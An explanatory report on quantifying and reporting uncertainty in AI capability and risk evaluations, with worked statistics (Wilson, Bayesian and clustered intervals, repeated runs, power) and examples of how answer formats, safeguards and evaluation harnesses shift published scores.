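# Reporting uncertainty and heterogeneity in AI capability and risk estimates

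## What capability scores and risk estimates are, and how they can vary

A capability score summarises how well an AI model did on a set of test tasks, usually as the percentage it got right. A risk estimate is a judgment of how likely the model is to contribute to some harm, and how large that harm would be. The companies that build the most advanced models, commonly called developers, produce both before a release and publish them in a model report, sometimes titled a "system card" or "model card". Governments, customers and outside researchers rely on these figures to decide how far to trust the model and what to require of the developer.

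Any capability score or risk estimate could have come out differently. The score might have changed if the developer had asked other questions or allowed the model more computing time, and specialists who agree on the score may still disagree about the danger. Published results often omit this uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 sets of results from evaluations of AI in hiring, and 21 of them gave a single figure with no measure of how much it might vary.

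### From a test to a release decision

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. In an invented example, a developer has a new language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) and wants to know whether it could help a person with little training do dangerous work in a biology laboratory. The developer tests troubleshooting, because experiments often fail and finding out why takes experience. Its staff write 100 questions, each describing a failed experiment and asking for the cause. The model answers each question once, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric, a list of what a correct answer must contain. Sixty answers pass, so the score is 60%.

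A capability score should estimate a specific quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two possible estimands. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the questions in the test, say 100 of them, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the much larger set of similar questions. A developer concerned about misuse wants generalized accuracy, because people in a laboratory won't face those exact 100 questions.

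Next, the developer compares the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own safety framework, or a law, requires added safeguards. Safeguards are technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help from the model. Because the threshold is a level of ability and the test yields a score, someone has to choose a score to represent the threshold. Here the developer has chosen 65%. The model scored 60%, so the developer concludes that it lacks the ability, judges the risk acceptable, and releases the model with its ordinary safeguards.

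Real developers work in roughly this way. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the leading companies use capability thresholds to decide which risks to accept, though they apply them unevenly. Some halt a release when a model reaches a threshold. Others set a series of thresholds, each requiring particular safety and security measures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model, and safeguard failures. With a margin of ten points, the invented developer would have to act at 55%, so the same score of 60% would lead to the opposite decision. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often omit such margins.

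### Capability is one ingredient of risk

A capability estimate describes what a model can do, while a risk estimate describes what may happen in the world. Safety standards define risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues warn that capability tests cannot measure risk on their own, and that developers have little guidance on how to use test results in a risk model.

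To estimate risk from its model's 60% score, the invented developer would also need to know how many people would attempt the dangerous work, how often they would fail without the model, how much less often they would fail with it, and how much harm a success would do. Two models with the same score can carry very different risks if anyone can download one but only a few vetted hospitals can use the other. The risk can also change while the score stays the same, for instance if laboratory equipment becomes cheaper.

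Risk estimates also come in several forms. The European code accepts a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix of probability against impact, or a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. A rating of "moderate risk" depends on the answers to all the questions above, while a figure of "60%" depends on none of them, though a reader who sees the two side by side may take them for the same kind of measurement.

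### Four reasons for a different number

Statistical uncertainty is the error that comes from testing a finite number of questions, runs or people. The developer's 100 questions are a sample of those it could have asked, and another 100 equally good questions might have produced a score of 55% or 66%. The model also adds some chance variation, because it can answer the same question differently when asked twice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that some of this variation remains even at the setting that should remove randomness from word choice.

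The usual way to express statistical uncertainty is a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that, if the test were repeated many times, would produce ranges containing the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. For 60 correct answers out of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. This includes the threshold of 65%, so the result doesn't establish that the model's true score is below the threshold. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, gives a similar example in which a model scores 83 out of 100. The interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87 may be no better. Asking more questions narrows the interval. If the developer had asked 1,000 questions and again found 60% correct, the interval would have run from about 57% to 63%, entirely below the threshold.

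Sensitivity is how far a result moves when someone changes a defensible choice in the test or the analysis. Suppose that in 8 of the 40 failures, the safeguards led the model to refuse and the grader marked the refusal wrong. The developer turns the safeguards off, asks those 8 questions again, and gets 6 correct answers. The score rises to 66%, above the threshold, with the same model and the same questions. Testing with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user would get, while testing with them off comes closer to what the model could do for somebody who has found a way around them. A stricter rubric might instead reject 4 of the original 60 correct answers and lower the score to 56%.

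Many such choices concern elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do. Poor elicitation can hide an ability that the model has. Testers can also inflate the score by adjusting their prompts on the same questions they later report results for. When government institutes jointly tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), the European Commission pointed out that small changes in the design of an evaluation can significantly alter its results.

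Heterogeneity means real differences in a result across tasks, users, languages or conditions. Suppose the model correctly answers 40 of the test's 50 questions on copying DNA (80%), 15 of the 30 on growing cells (50%) and 5 of the 20 on purifying proteins (25%). Its overall score is 60%, which doesn't match its score on any of the three topics. If the feared misuse depends mainly on copying DNA, the 80% score should be compared with the threshold, and its confidence interval (about 67% to 89%) is entirely above 65%. Adding more questions would make each topic's score more precise but wouldn't reduce the real differences between topics.

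Results also depend on the user. A specialist may get far more out of the same model than a beginner, and someone who rewords a request hundreds of times may succeed where a single attempt fails. Food-safety scientists have long distinguished such differences from gaps in knowledge. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) explain in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, that the two have different implications for how to manage a risk and how to reduce the uncertainty about it. A developer can restrict a group of users if it knows the danger is concentrated in that group, but otherwise it needs to find out where the danger is.

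Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, for example about which threat scenario or model of risk is right. Suppose the developer had a perfect measurement, exactly 60% on every topic and under every reasonable set-up. It still would not know whether a model that explains failed experiments on paper helps a beginner in the laboratory, who may not notice the detail that the written question supplied. The people it worries about might also give up much earlier because they lack materials, in which case troubleshooting would hardly matter. Or 65% may be the wrong score to represent the dangerous ability. One expert could therefore see a negligible risk in the 60% while another sees a serious one. More questions of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, but a study of beginners in a real laboratory might. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* found no standard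 way to report this kind of uncertainty, in AI or in other disciplines.

Whether a difference in scores counts as heterogeneity or sensitivity depends on the target quantity, which is another reason to state that quantity. Suppose the developer translates its questions into Korean and the score drops to 52%. The drop is heterogeneity if the aim is to learn how well the model serves speakers of different languages, but sensitivity if the questions were meant only to measure knowledge of biology and either language would have done.

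Other authors draw similar distinctions in different terms. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) separates the uncertainty of a finite sample from sensitivity to changes in wording, context and how a model uses computing power as it answers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report evaluations, lists sampling, measurement, elicitation, and variability in the grader and the model. Benford and colleagues use "uncertainty" for every limit on an assessor's knowledge, so the word without a qualifier in a model report may mean any of these.

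### What a confidence interval leaves out

A standard confidence interval for the invented test is calculated from 100 answers, each marked right or wrong. It describes how the average score would vary if someone repeatedly drew 100 new questions while keeping the prompt, grader, safeguards and mix of topics the same. Anything held fixed adds nothing to the interval's width, and sensitivity, heterogeneity and epistemic uncertainty all concern what is held fixed.

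The 66% scored with the safeguards off falls within the interval of 50% to 69% only by coincidence. With 1,000 questions, the interval would shrink to 57% to 63%, but turning the safeguards off would still raise the score by about six points, putting it outside the interval. A bigger test gives a more precise score, but only for one set-up, so a narrow interval can make a result look more settled than it is.

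In health economics, for example, the body that assesses treatments for England's National Health Service compares their cost with a threshold price for an additional year of life in good health. One research team estimated that this price should be £12,936, with an 89% probability that it was below £20,000. Zamora and Towse (2023), in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, found that this probability reflected only the statistical error in the estimated effect of spending on deaths. It left out the uncertainty in the further assumptions the team had used to convert deaths into years of good health. Under other assumptions that Zamora and Towse consider plausible, the estimated price was between £20,000 and £30,000.

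Analysts can build a range that covers more sources of uncertainty than the standard interval. If the developer draws its prompts at random from a stated list and repeats the whole test with each, the range can include differences between prompts. For risk, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents whole distributions that reflect the epistemic uncertainty of the experts behind the estimates. These ranges measure different things from the standard interval, so each needs a statement of what varied and what stayed fixed. Benford and colleagues say that assessors must also describe in words, next to the number, every source of uncertainty they could not include in it, because the number holds only under the assumptions they made about those sources.

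### Who uses the number

To decide on a release, the developer needs assurance that the model lacks the ability the threshold describes, so the highest score that competent elicitation can reach is more useful than a typical one. Benford and colleagues have assessors describe the uncertainty and decision-makers settle what to do about it, but the developer has both jobs because it runs the first test and decides on the release.

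An assessing body is any organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. One kind is an independent evaluator, such as a private firm or a research group. An independent evaluator needs the model version, settings, prompts and scoring rules. If it measures a score of 68% where the developer measured 60%, it can't tell without those details whether the difference came from chance, a different set-up or a mistake. ISED adds that evaluators should disclose their ties to the developer.

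Government institutes also test models and work on testing methods. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten members of the network that wrote the guidance on automated evaluation, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Institutes compare models from several companies over several years, so a score is of little use to them unless they know that the set-ups match or how they differ.

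The European Commission's *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. To judge whether a company has met this duty, the regulator enforcing it needs to know the range of possible answers and how likely they are, neither of which a figure of 60% gives on its own. Benford and colleagues consider this the primary information for any decision-maker.

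Readers of a model report, such as a hospital considering buying access or a legislator's adviser, usually have only the report itself. They need to know what the test was for, which users and conditions it represents, and how much the score would change with different users or conditions. Some of the evidence has to stay private, because a published set of questions about weapons could help an attacker, and developers could train later models on it. For that evidence, readers rely on attestation, a signed statement by an outside party that it has seen and checked the material.

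## Statistical uncertainty in test scores

The model in the earlier example answered 83 of 100 questions correctly. The uncertainty in its 83% score depends on which of NIST's two target quantities the developer wants to estimate: benchmark accuracy (on these 100 questions) or generalized accuracy (on all similar questions). The best estimate may be 83% for both, but their uncertainty intervals differ.

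Benchmark accuracy is measured on a fixed set of questions, so only the model's answers can vary. If a model gave the same answers every time, one run would measure its benchmark accuracy exactly, and the interval would have no width. Estimates of generalized accuracy also have error from the choice of questions, which repeating the same questions does not reduce. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's February 2026 study, illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ significantly (by more than chance would readily explain) in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, the model that did better on this test may not do better on another test of the same kind.

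NIST also demonstrates a way to estimate generalized accuracy that is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, each AI model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the gap between them sets the chance *p* of a correct answer:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The analyst treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a population and estimates how much they vary. This separates between-question variation in the results, which comes from a model doing better on some questions than on others, from within-question variation, which comes from it answering the same question differently on different runs.

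NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from plain averages, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals are reliable only if further assumptions about the questions hold, and the method offers some ways to check those assumptions. The method's difficulty estimates also showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models.

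The split can also guide the design of the next test. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a group of models averaged about 83%. On the first, which consists of word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the second, which asks whether an argument is logically valid, performance differed less between questions, but the answers to any one question varied more. Repeating the questions would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score.

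### The standard error

The usual measure of statistical uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a score and the true value. For a test marked right or wrong, its formula takes only a few steps to derive. Score each answer 1 or 0 and let the true rate of correct answers be *p*. An answer lies 1 − *p* above the true rate with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*. The average squared distance, called the variance, is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent answers add up, so the total number correct out of *n* has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* to get an average divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

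SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 83 correct out of 100, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 3.8 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

With enough questions, the average score follows a bell curve (the central limit theorem), with 95% of the curve within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this normal approximation for language-model tests. Here it gives a 95% confidence interval of 83% plus or minus 7.4 points, or about 75.6% to 90.4%.

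The calculation has a weak spot, since it puts the observed 83% into the formula where the unknown true rate belongs. The Wilson interval avoids this by trying every possible true rate and keeping those that could plausibly have produced the score. If the true rate were 74.5%, the standard error would be about 4.4 points, and a score of 83% would lie just within 1.96 standard errors of it. If the true rate were 89.1%, the standard error would be about 3.1 points, and 83% would again lie just within reach. The Wilson interval therefore runs from about 74.5% to 89.1%. In one formula, with *z* = 1.96 and *p* now standing for the observed score, it is:

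(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The two methods differ by only about a point here, and either would do for most purposes. The gap grows as the test gets smaller or the score approaches 0% or 100%.

### Questions that come in groups

Both intervals require the questions to be independent. Test writers often set several questions about one passage of text, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong, so five such questions carry less information than five unrelated ones.

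Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the model did better than its average on both questions or worse on both, and negative when it did better on one and worse on the other:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × the sum, over ordered pairs in the same group, of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

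Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the two scores and *s̄* is the average score over the whole test. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled the standard error for MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, but raised it by only a tenth for RACE-H, another reading test.

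When the groups are all the same size, a shortcut from survey statistics gives nearly the same answer. It multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of questions per group and *ρ* is the correlation between scores within a group. Suppose the 100 laboratory questions in the earlier example, of which the model answered 60 correctly, came in 20 groups of 5, each group about one experiment, and the correlation was 0.5. The factor is √(1 + 4 × 0.5) = √3, or about 1.7. The standard error rises from 4.9 points to 8.5, and the interval widens from roughly 50–69% to roughly 43–77%. The 100 questions then give about as precise an estimate as 33 independent ones would.

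Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing problems from fewer sources on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when each of 100 problems came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten variants each of ten templates. In the second case, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as in the first but contained the true value only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.03, but drawing 40 tasks from two projects still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0. Because the correlation differs so much between benchmarks, developers have to measure it for each one.

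Measuring the correlation within groups is hard when a test has few groups, because the groups are the sample. Qiu computed intervals by resampling whole groups from the test, an approach closely related to Miller's. These intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Taking the correlation from a pilot study or from earlier models' results worked much better, and those intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated tests. This failed for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, which matter for misuse because an attacker can often try again. For these scores, the intervals contained the true value as little as 76% of the time.

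### Why more runs do not replace more questions

A model's answers vary between runs for several reasons. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists the random choice of words, differences in hardware behaviour and randomness in the environment in which an agent works. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. If each of *n* independent questions gets *K* runs, Miller's formula for the variance of the score is:

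variance = (between-question variance + within-question variance / *K*) / *n*

More runs per question reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. The standard errors below are calculated from these variances.

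| Questions | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |

Asking 400 questions once each gives a more precise estimate of generalized accuracy than asking 100 questions a hundred times each, with one twenty-fifth as many answers. For benchmark accuracy, repeating questions works as well as adding new ones. A developer that reports it "ran the test 100 times" has therefore measured performance on those questions very precisely, but not very precisely measured the ability behind it.

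A common mistake is to pool all the runs as if each were a new question. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) simulated 99 programming problems with five runs each and calculated a 95% Wilson interval from the 495 results. This interval was too narrow for generalized accuracy, which it contained only 60% to 72% of the time, and wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, which it almost always contained. Averaging the runs for each question first, then calculating the standard error from those averages, corrects the problem for generalized accuracy.

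Running each question only once also hides how much a model's score would vary between runs. One model might always get the same 50 of 100 questions right, while another has an even chance on every question. If both score 50 on a single run, the results can't distinguish them, even though the first would score 50 every time and the second could easily have scored 45 or 55. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves that an interval valid for both cases has to stay wide, even when the score exactly matches the model's true benchmark accuracy.

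Some testers try to remove noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against this unless the low setting is the one under study. At zero temperature, a model always gives the answer it considers most probable, so its chance of getting a true-or-false question right can go from 60% to 100%, or from 40% to 0%. This removes the noise within each question but increases the differences between questions. In one of Miller's examples the between-question variance triples, and in another the expected score rises from 67% to 75%. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without first reasoning in text, Miller suggests using the probability it gives to the correct option as the score, which removes the within-question noise without changing the model.

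### Comparing two models

Suppose another model gets 87 of the same 100 questions right. The two models' answers are correlated, since a hard question tends to be hard for both. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares this to measuring the same patients before and after a treatment. If the answers were independent, the variances would add, so the standard error of the four-point difference would be about 5.0 points and the 95% interval would run from about −6 to +14.

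Miller's paired comparison uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question. Suppose both models were right on 81 questions and both wrong on 11, while the first alone was right on 2 and the rival alone on 6. Only the last 8 questions distinguish the models. The standard error of the difference falls to about 2.8 points, and the interval narrows to roughly −1.5 to +9.5. The interval still includes zero but now excludes any large advantage for the first model. In general, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the scores. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

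Readers can't make this calculation from two published percentages. Miller therefore asks developers to report the difference between the models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. Publishing the result on each question, where security permits, would also let readers make it.

Charts often make differences look more certain than they are. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that many laboratories draw error bars of one standard error on either side of the score. For a score of 83 out of 100, the bar runs from about 79% to 87%. It should contain the true value about 68% of the time, not 95%, but readers tend to treat it as near certainty. Many charts also leave the bars unlabelled. Anthropic labelled one set of bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", but did not name the quantity plotted.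 A bootstrap resamples the observed results many times to see how much the score varies. If that procedure resampled only repeated answers to the same problems, the bars showed uncertainty about accuracy on those problems and left out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

Checking by eye whether two 95% intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the scores differ, even when the intervals are properly labelled. As Arawjo notes, when two 95% intervals just touch, chance would produce a difference that large only about 0.6% of the time, so scores whose intervals overlap slightly can still differ significantly. Reporting an interval for the difference itself avoids this problem. Arawjo also proposes bars that fade gradually towards the 99.9% limits, because sharp ends encourage readers to treat values as simply inside or outside the interval. It is unknown whether better statistics would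 change anyone's decisions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) raises the question but does not test it on users.

### Small tests and zero successes

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often small, because each task takes experts a long time to write or a model a long time to attempt. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of tests of 3 to 100 questions, with known true accuracies, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the 95% interval from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, because resampling a few results can't add variation missing from them.

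The normal approximation is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. On a real test of 20 tool-use tasks, some of its intervals extended above 100%, and others had zero width because a model got every task right or every task wrong. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian credible interval. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each true success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate was equally plausible at first, the updated distribution for *s* successes and *f* failures is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*), and the interval is the middle 95% of it. For 83 successes out of 100, this runs from about 74% to 89%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Another option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least the stated coverage but tends to be wider than necessary.

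Bayesian methods also extend to clustered questions and paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues found that, in small tests of these kinds, only Bayesian methods kept close to the stated coverage. A developer could choose a convenient prior, so the researchers use flat ones. When they simulated models much better or worse than a flat prior would suggest, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true value at least as often as those from the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues set no minimum number of questions for the normal approximation, but they agree with Miller that it works well with thousands.

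The choice of method matters most when a model never succeeds. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 30 runs, the normal approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 30 failures don't prove that success is impossible. A better upper bound is the success rate at which 30 straight failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If the rate is *p*, that chance is (1 − *p*)³⁰, and setting it equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, which guards only against underestimating the rate.

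The two-sided Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 11.4%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) reports this interval for language models that never displayed a certain behaviour in 30 runs. It is wider because it allows for error in both directions. Either figure is defensible if the report names the method. Both are far from zero in practical terms. At a success rate of 9.5%, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The developer would need about 300 runs without a success to bring the one-sided bound down to 1%. Even then, the bound would apply only to that task, and the developer would have learned little about similar ones.

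### Three of ten and six of ten

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published two results from small samples that many readers will have compared. Both come from "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) with 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model, succeeded in 6 of 10.

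The observed success rate doubled from 3 out of 10 to 6 out of 10, but the 95% Wilson intervals overlap widely, at about 11% to 60% and about 31% to 83%. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that if the two checkpoints were equally able, a gap at least this large would occur in more than a third of such comparisons. With flat priors, the Bayesian calculation that Bowyer and colleagues describe gives about a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate. These two results are compatible. Improvement is more likely than not, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish it or estimate its size.

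Other evidence points to improvement. The newer checkpoint completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never completed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* likewise describes an early checkpoint close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a much stronger later one, but it is not fully independent because it draws partly on AISI's testing. GPT-5.5's figure shows how much a single attempt can matter. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's initial result as 2 completions in 10, while AISI's May post gives 3 in 10.

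AISI also reports how far the model got, which uses more of the information in each attempt. The first checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model. The steps in one attempt depend on each other, so ten attempts do not amount to 320 independent observations. The shaded bands in AISI's charts of this progress run from the worst attempt to the best. They are not confidence intervals, which generally narrow as a tester adds attempts, while these bands can only stay the same or widen. In a separate chart of how long a task models can complete, AISI plots and labels 95% ranges, much as the research non-profit METR does for software tasks.

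### Power and the absence of evidence

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. If the two checkpoints' true success rates were 30% and 60%, an ordinary test at the 5% level with ten attempts per checkpoint would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. A power of 80%, the usual target, would require about 40 attempts per checkpoint.

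Miller gives a formula for tests in which two models answer the same questions:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K*_A + *σ*²_B/*K*_B) / *δ*²

Here *n* is the number of questions and *δ* is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. The variance *ω*² measures how much the difference between the models' expected scores varies across questions. Each model has within-question variance *σ*² and answers each question *K* times. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power. With *ω*² = 1/9 and no within-question noise, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions. If each model instead answers every question once and *σ*² = 1/6, as in Miller's earlier example, it takes about 3,900.

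The same formula can give the smallest difference that an existing test is likely to detect. For 198 questions with those variances, Miller finds that this difference is about 13 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. A developer can use this calculation to decide whether the test is worth running.

Low power matters most when a developer treats a non-significant difference as evidence of safety. Suppose its previous model, which it had judged safe, scored 55 out of 100 on the laboratory questions and the new one scores 60. Without the results for each question, the interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +19 points. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a gain of 19 points, so they don't show that the new model adds no danger. A smaller test would have produced a wider interval and made a non-significant result more likely, which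 gives a developer hoping for reassurance an incentive to use fewer questions.

To show that a capability is absent, or at least below some level, the developer should state in advance the largest score or gain it could accept, then show that the upper end of the interval is below that limit. If the limit were a gain of ten points, an interval that reaches 19 points would fail. The 30 runs without a success would pass if the limit were a 10% success rate, but not if it were 5%.

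### What a report must state with each score

With each score, a developer should report at a minimum the number of items, the number of runs per item, the target quantity, the interval method and the confidence level. Two sentences are enough for the opening example: "The model answered 83 of 100 independent questions correctly, with one run of each. As an estimate of accuracy on similar questions, this has a 95% Wilson interval of 74.5% to 89.1%." If the questions come in groups, the developer should also report the number of groups, as Miller recommends, and use an interval that accounts for the grouping. For the April cyber result, the target quantity would be the success rate on that one range, estimated from one item and ten runs. Readers would then know not to take 11% to 60% as an estimate for other networks.

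The developer also has to decide which variation belongs in the interval. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates error that shrinks with more questions, equivalent prompt wordings or repeated runs from error that depends on the choice of temperature, model or scoring method. It recommends reporting the effect of those choices separately, as sensitivity, unless the tester has averaged over several of them.

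## How results change with the test set-up and the analysis

Decisions made before or after a test can greatly change the published figure. Beforehand, the test's designers decide how the model will answer, what tools and computing budget it will have, whether its safeguards stay on and what counts as success. Afterwards, analysts decide how to calculate the figure from the results.

### Answer formats, graders and safeguards

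The Virology Capabilities Test, from the research organisation SecureBio, measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. OpenAI ran it on its o3 model in a single-answer format, in which the model picks one correct option from a list. o3 scored 59%, the same as an earlier model, o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, in which the model has to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

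Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may be saturated, so that its scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Part of the difference may instead be due to OpenAI's use of an early version of the test with slightly different questions. Still, a developer that considered o1 safe and wanted to know whether o3 was more capable would have reached opposite answers depending on the format.

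Comparisons with people also depend on the test format. SecureBio's human experts took the harder version of the test, while Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the single-answer version. Comparing the two scores directly, as Reed and colleagues do with a warning, favors the model.

Results depend on how the work is graded as well as on the task. The non-profit METR mostly uses tasks that software can mark automatically. On its page of current results and methods, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR notes that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole. For example, a program can pass every automatic check but still be too poorly organised to use.

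Testers can keep refusals from counting as wrong answers by asking the developer for a version of the model without safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received both the finished model and a "railfree" version, which evidently had the safeguards removed.

### The software around the model

To take a test, a model needs a program called a harness, or scaffold, which passes it the task, carries out the actions it chooses and controls how much of the earlier conversation it can see. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can affect results. It consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores well if it works out the rules and finishes in few actions compared with people.

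In July 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark partly because of the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. It also dropped the oldest part of the game record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a replacement that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With this replacement, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its products use them.

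ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives these scores for the benchmark's semi-private games:

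| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under the other, and the higher score cost less to obtain, about $19,000 against $26,000. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness but by only about 3 points under the Provider Adapter. Under the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. A tester who had varied reasoning effort only with the adapter would have concluded that it hardly mattered. Testers who change one setting at a time can miss large effects that appear only when settings are combined.

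Many readers first saw the 99.9% next to a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and the outlet admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap between them is 55 points instead of 92, which is still a very large improvement. The other 37 points of the advertised gap came from the change of harness.

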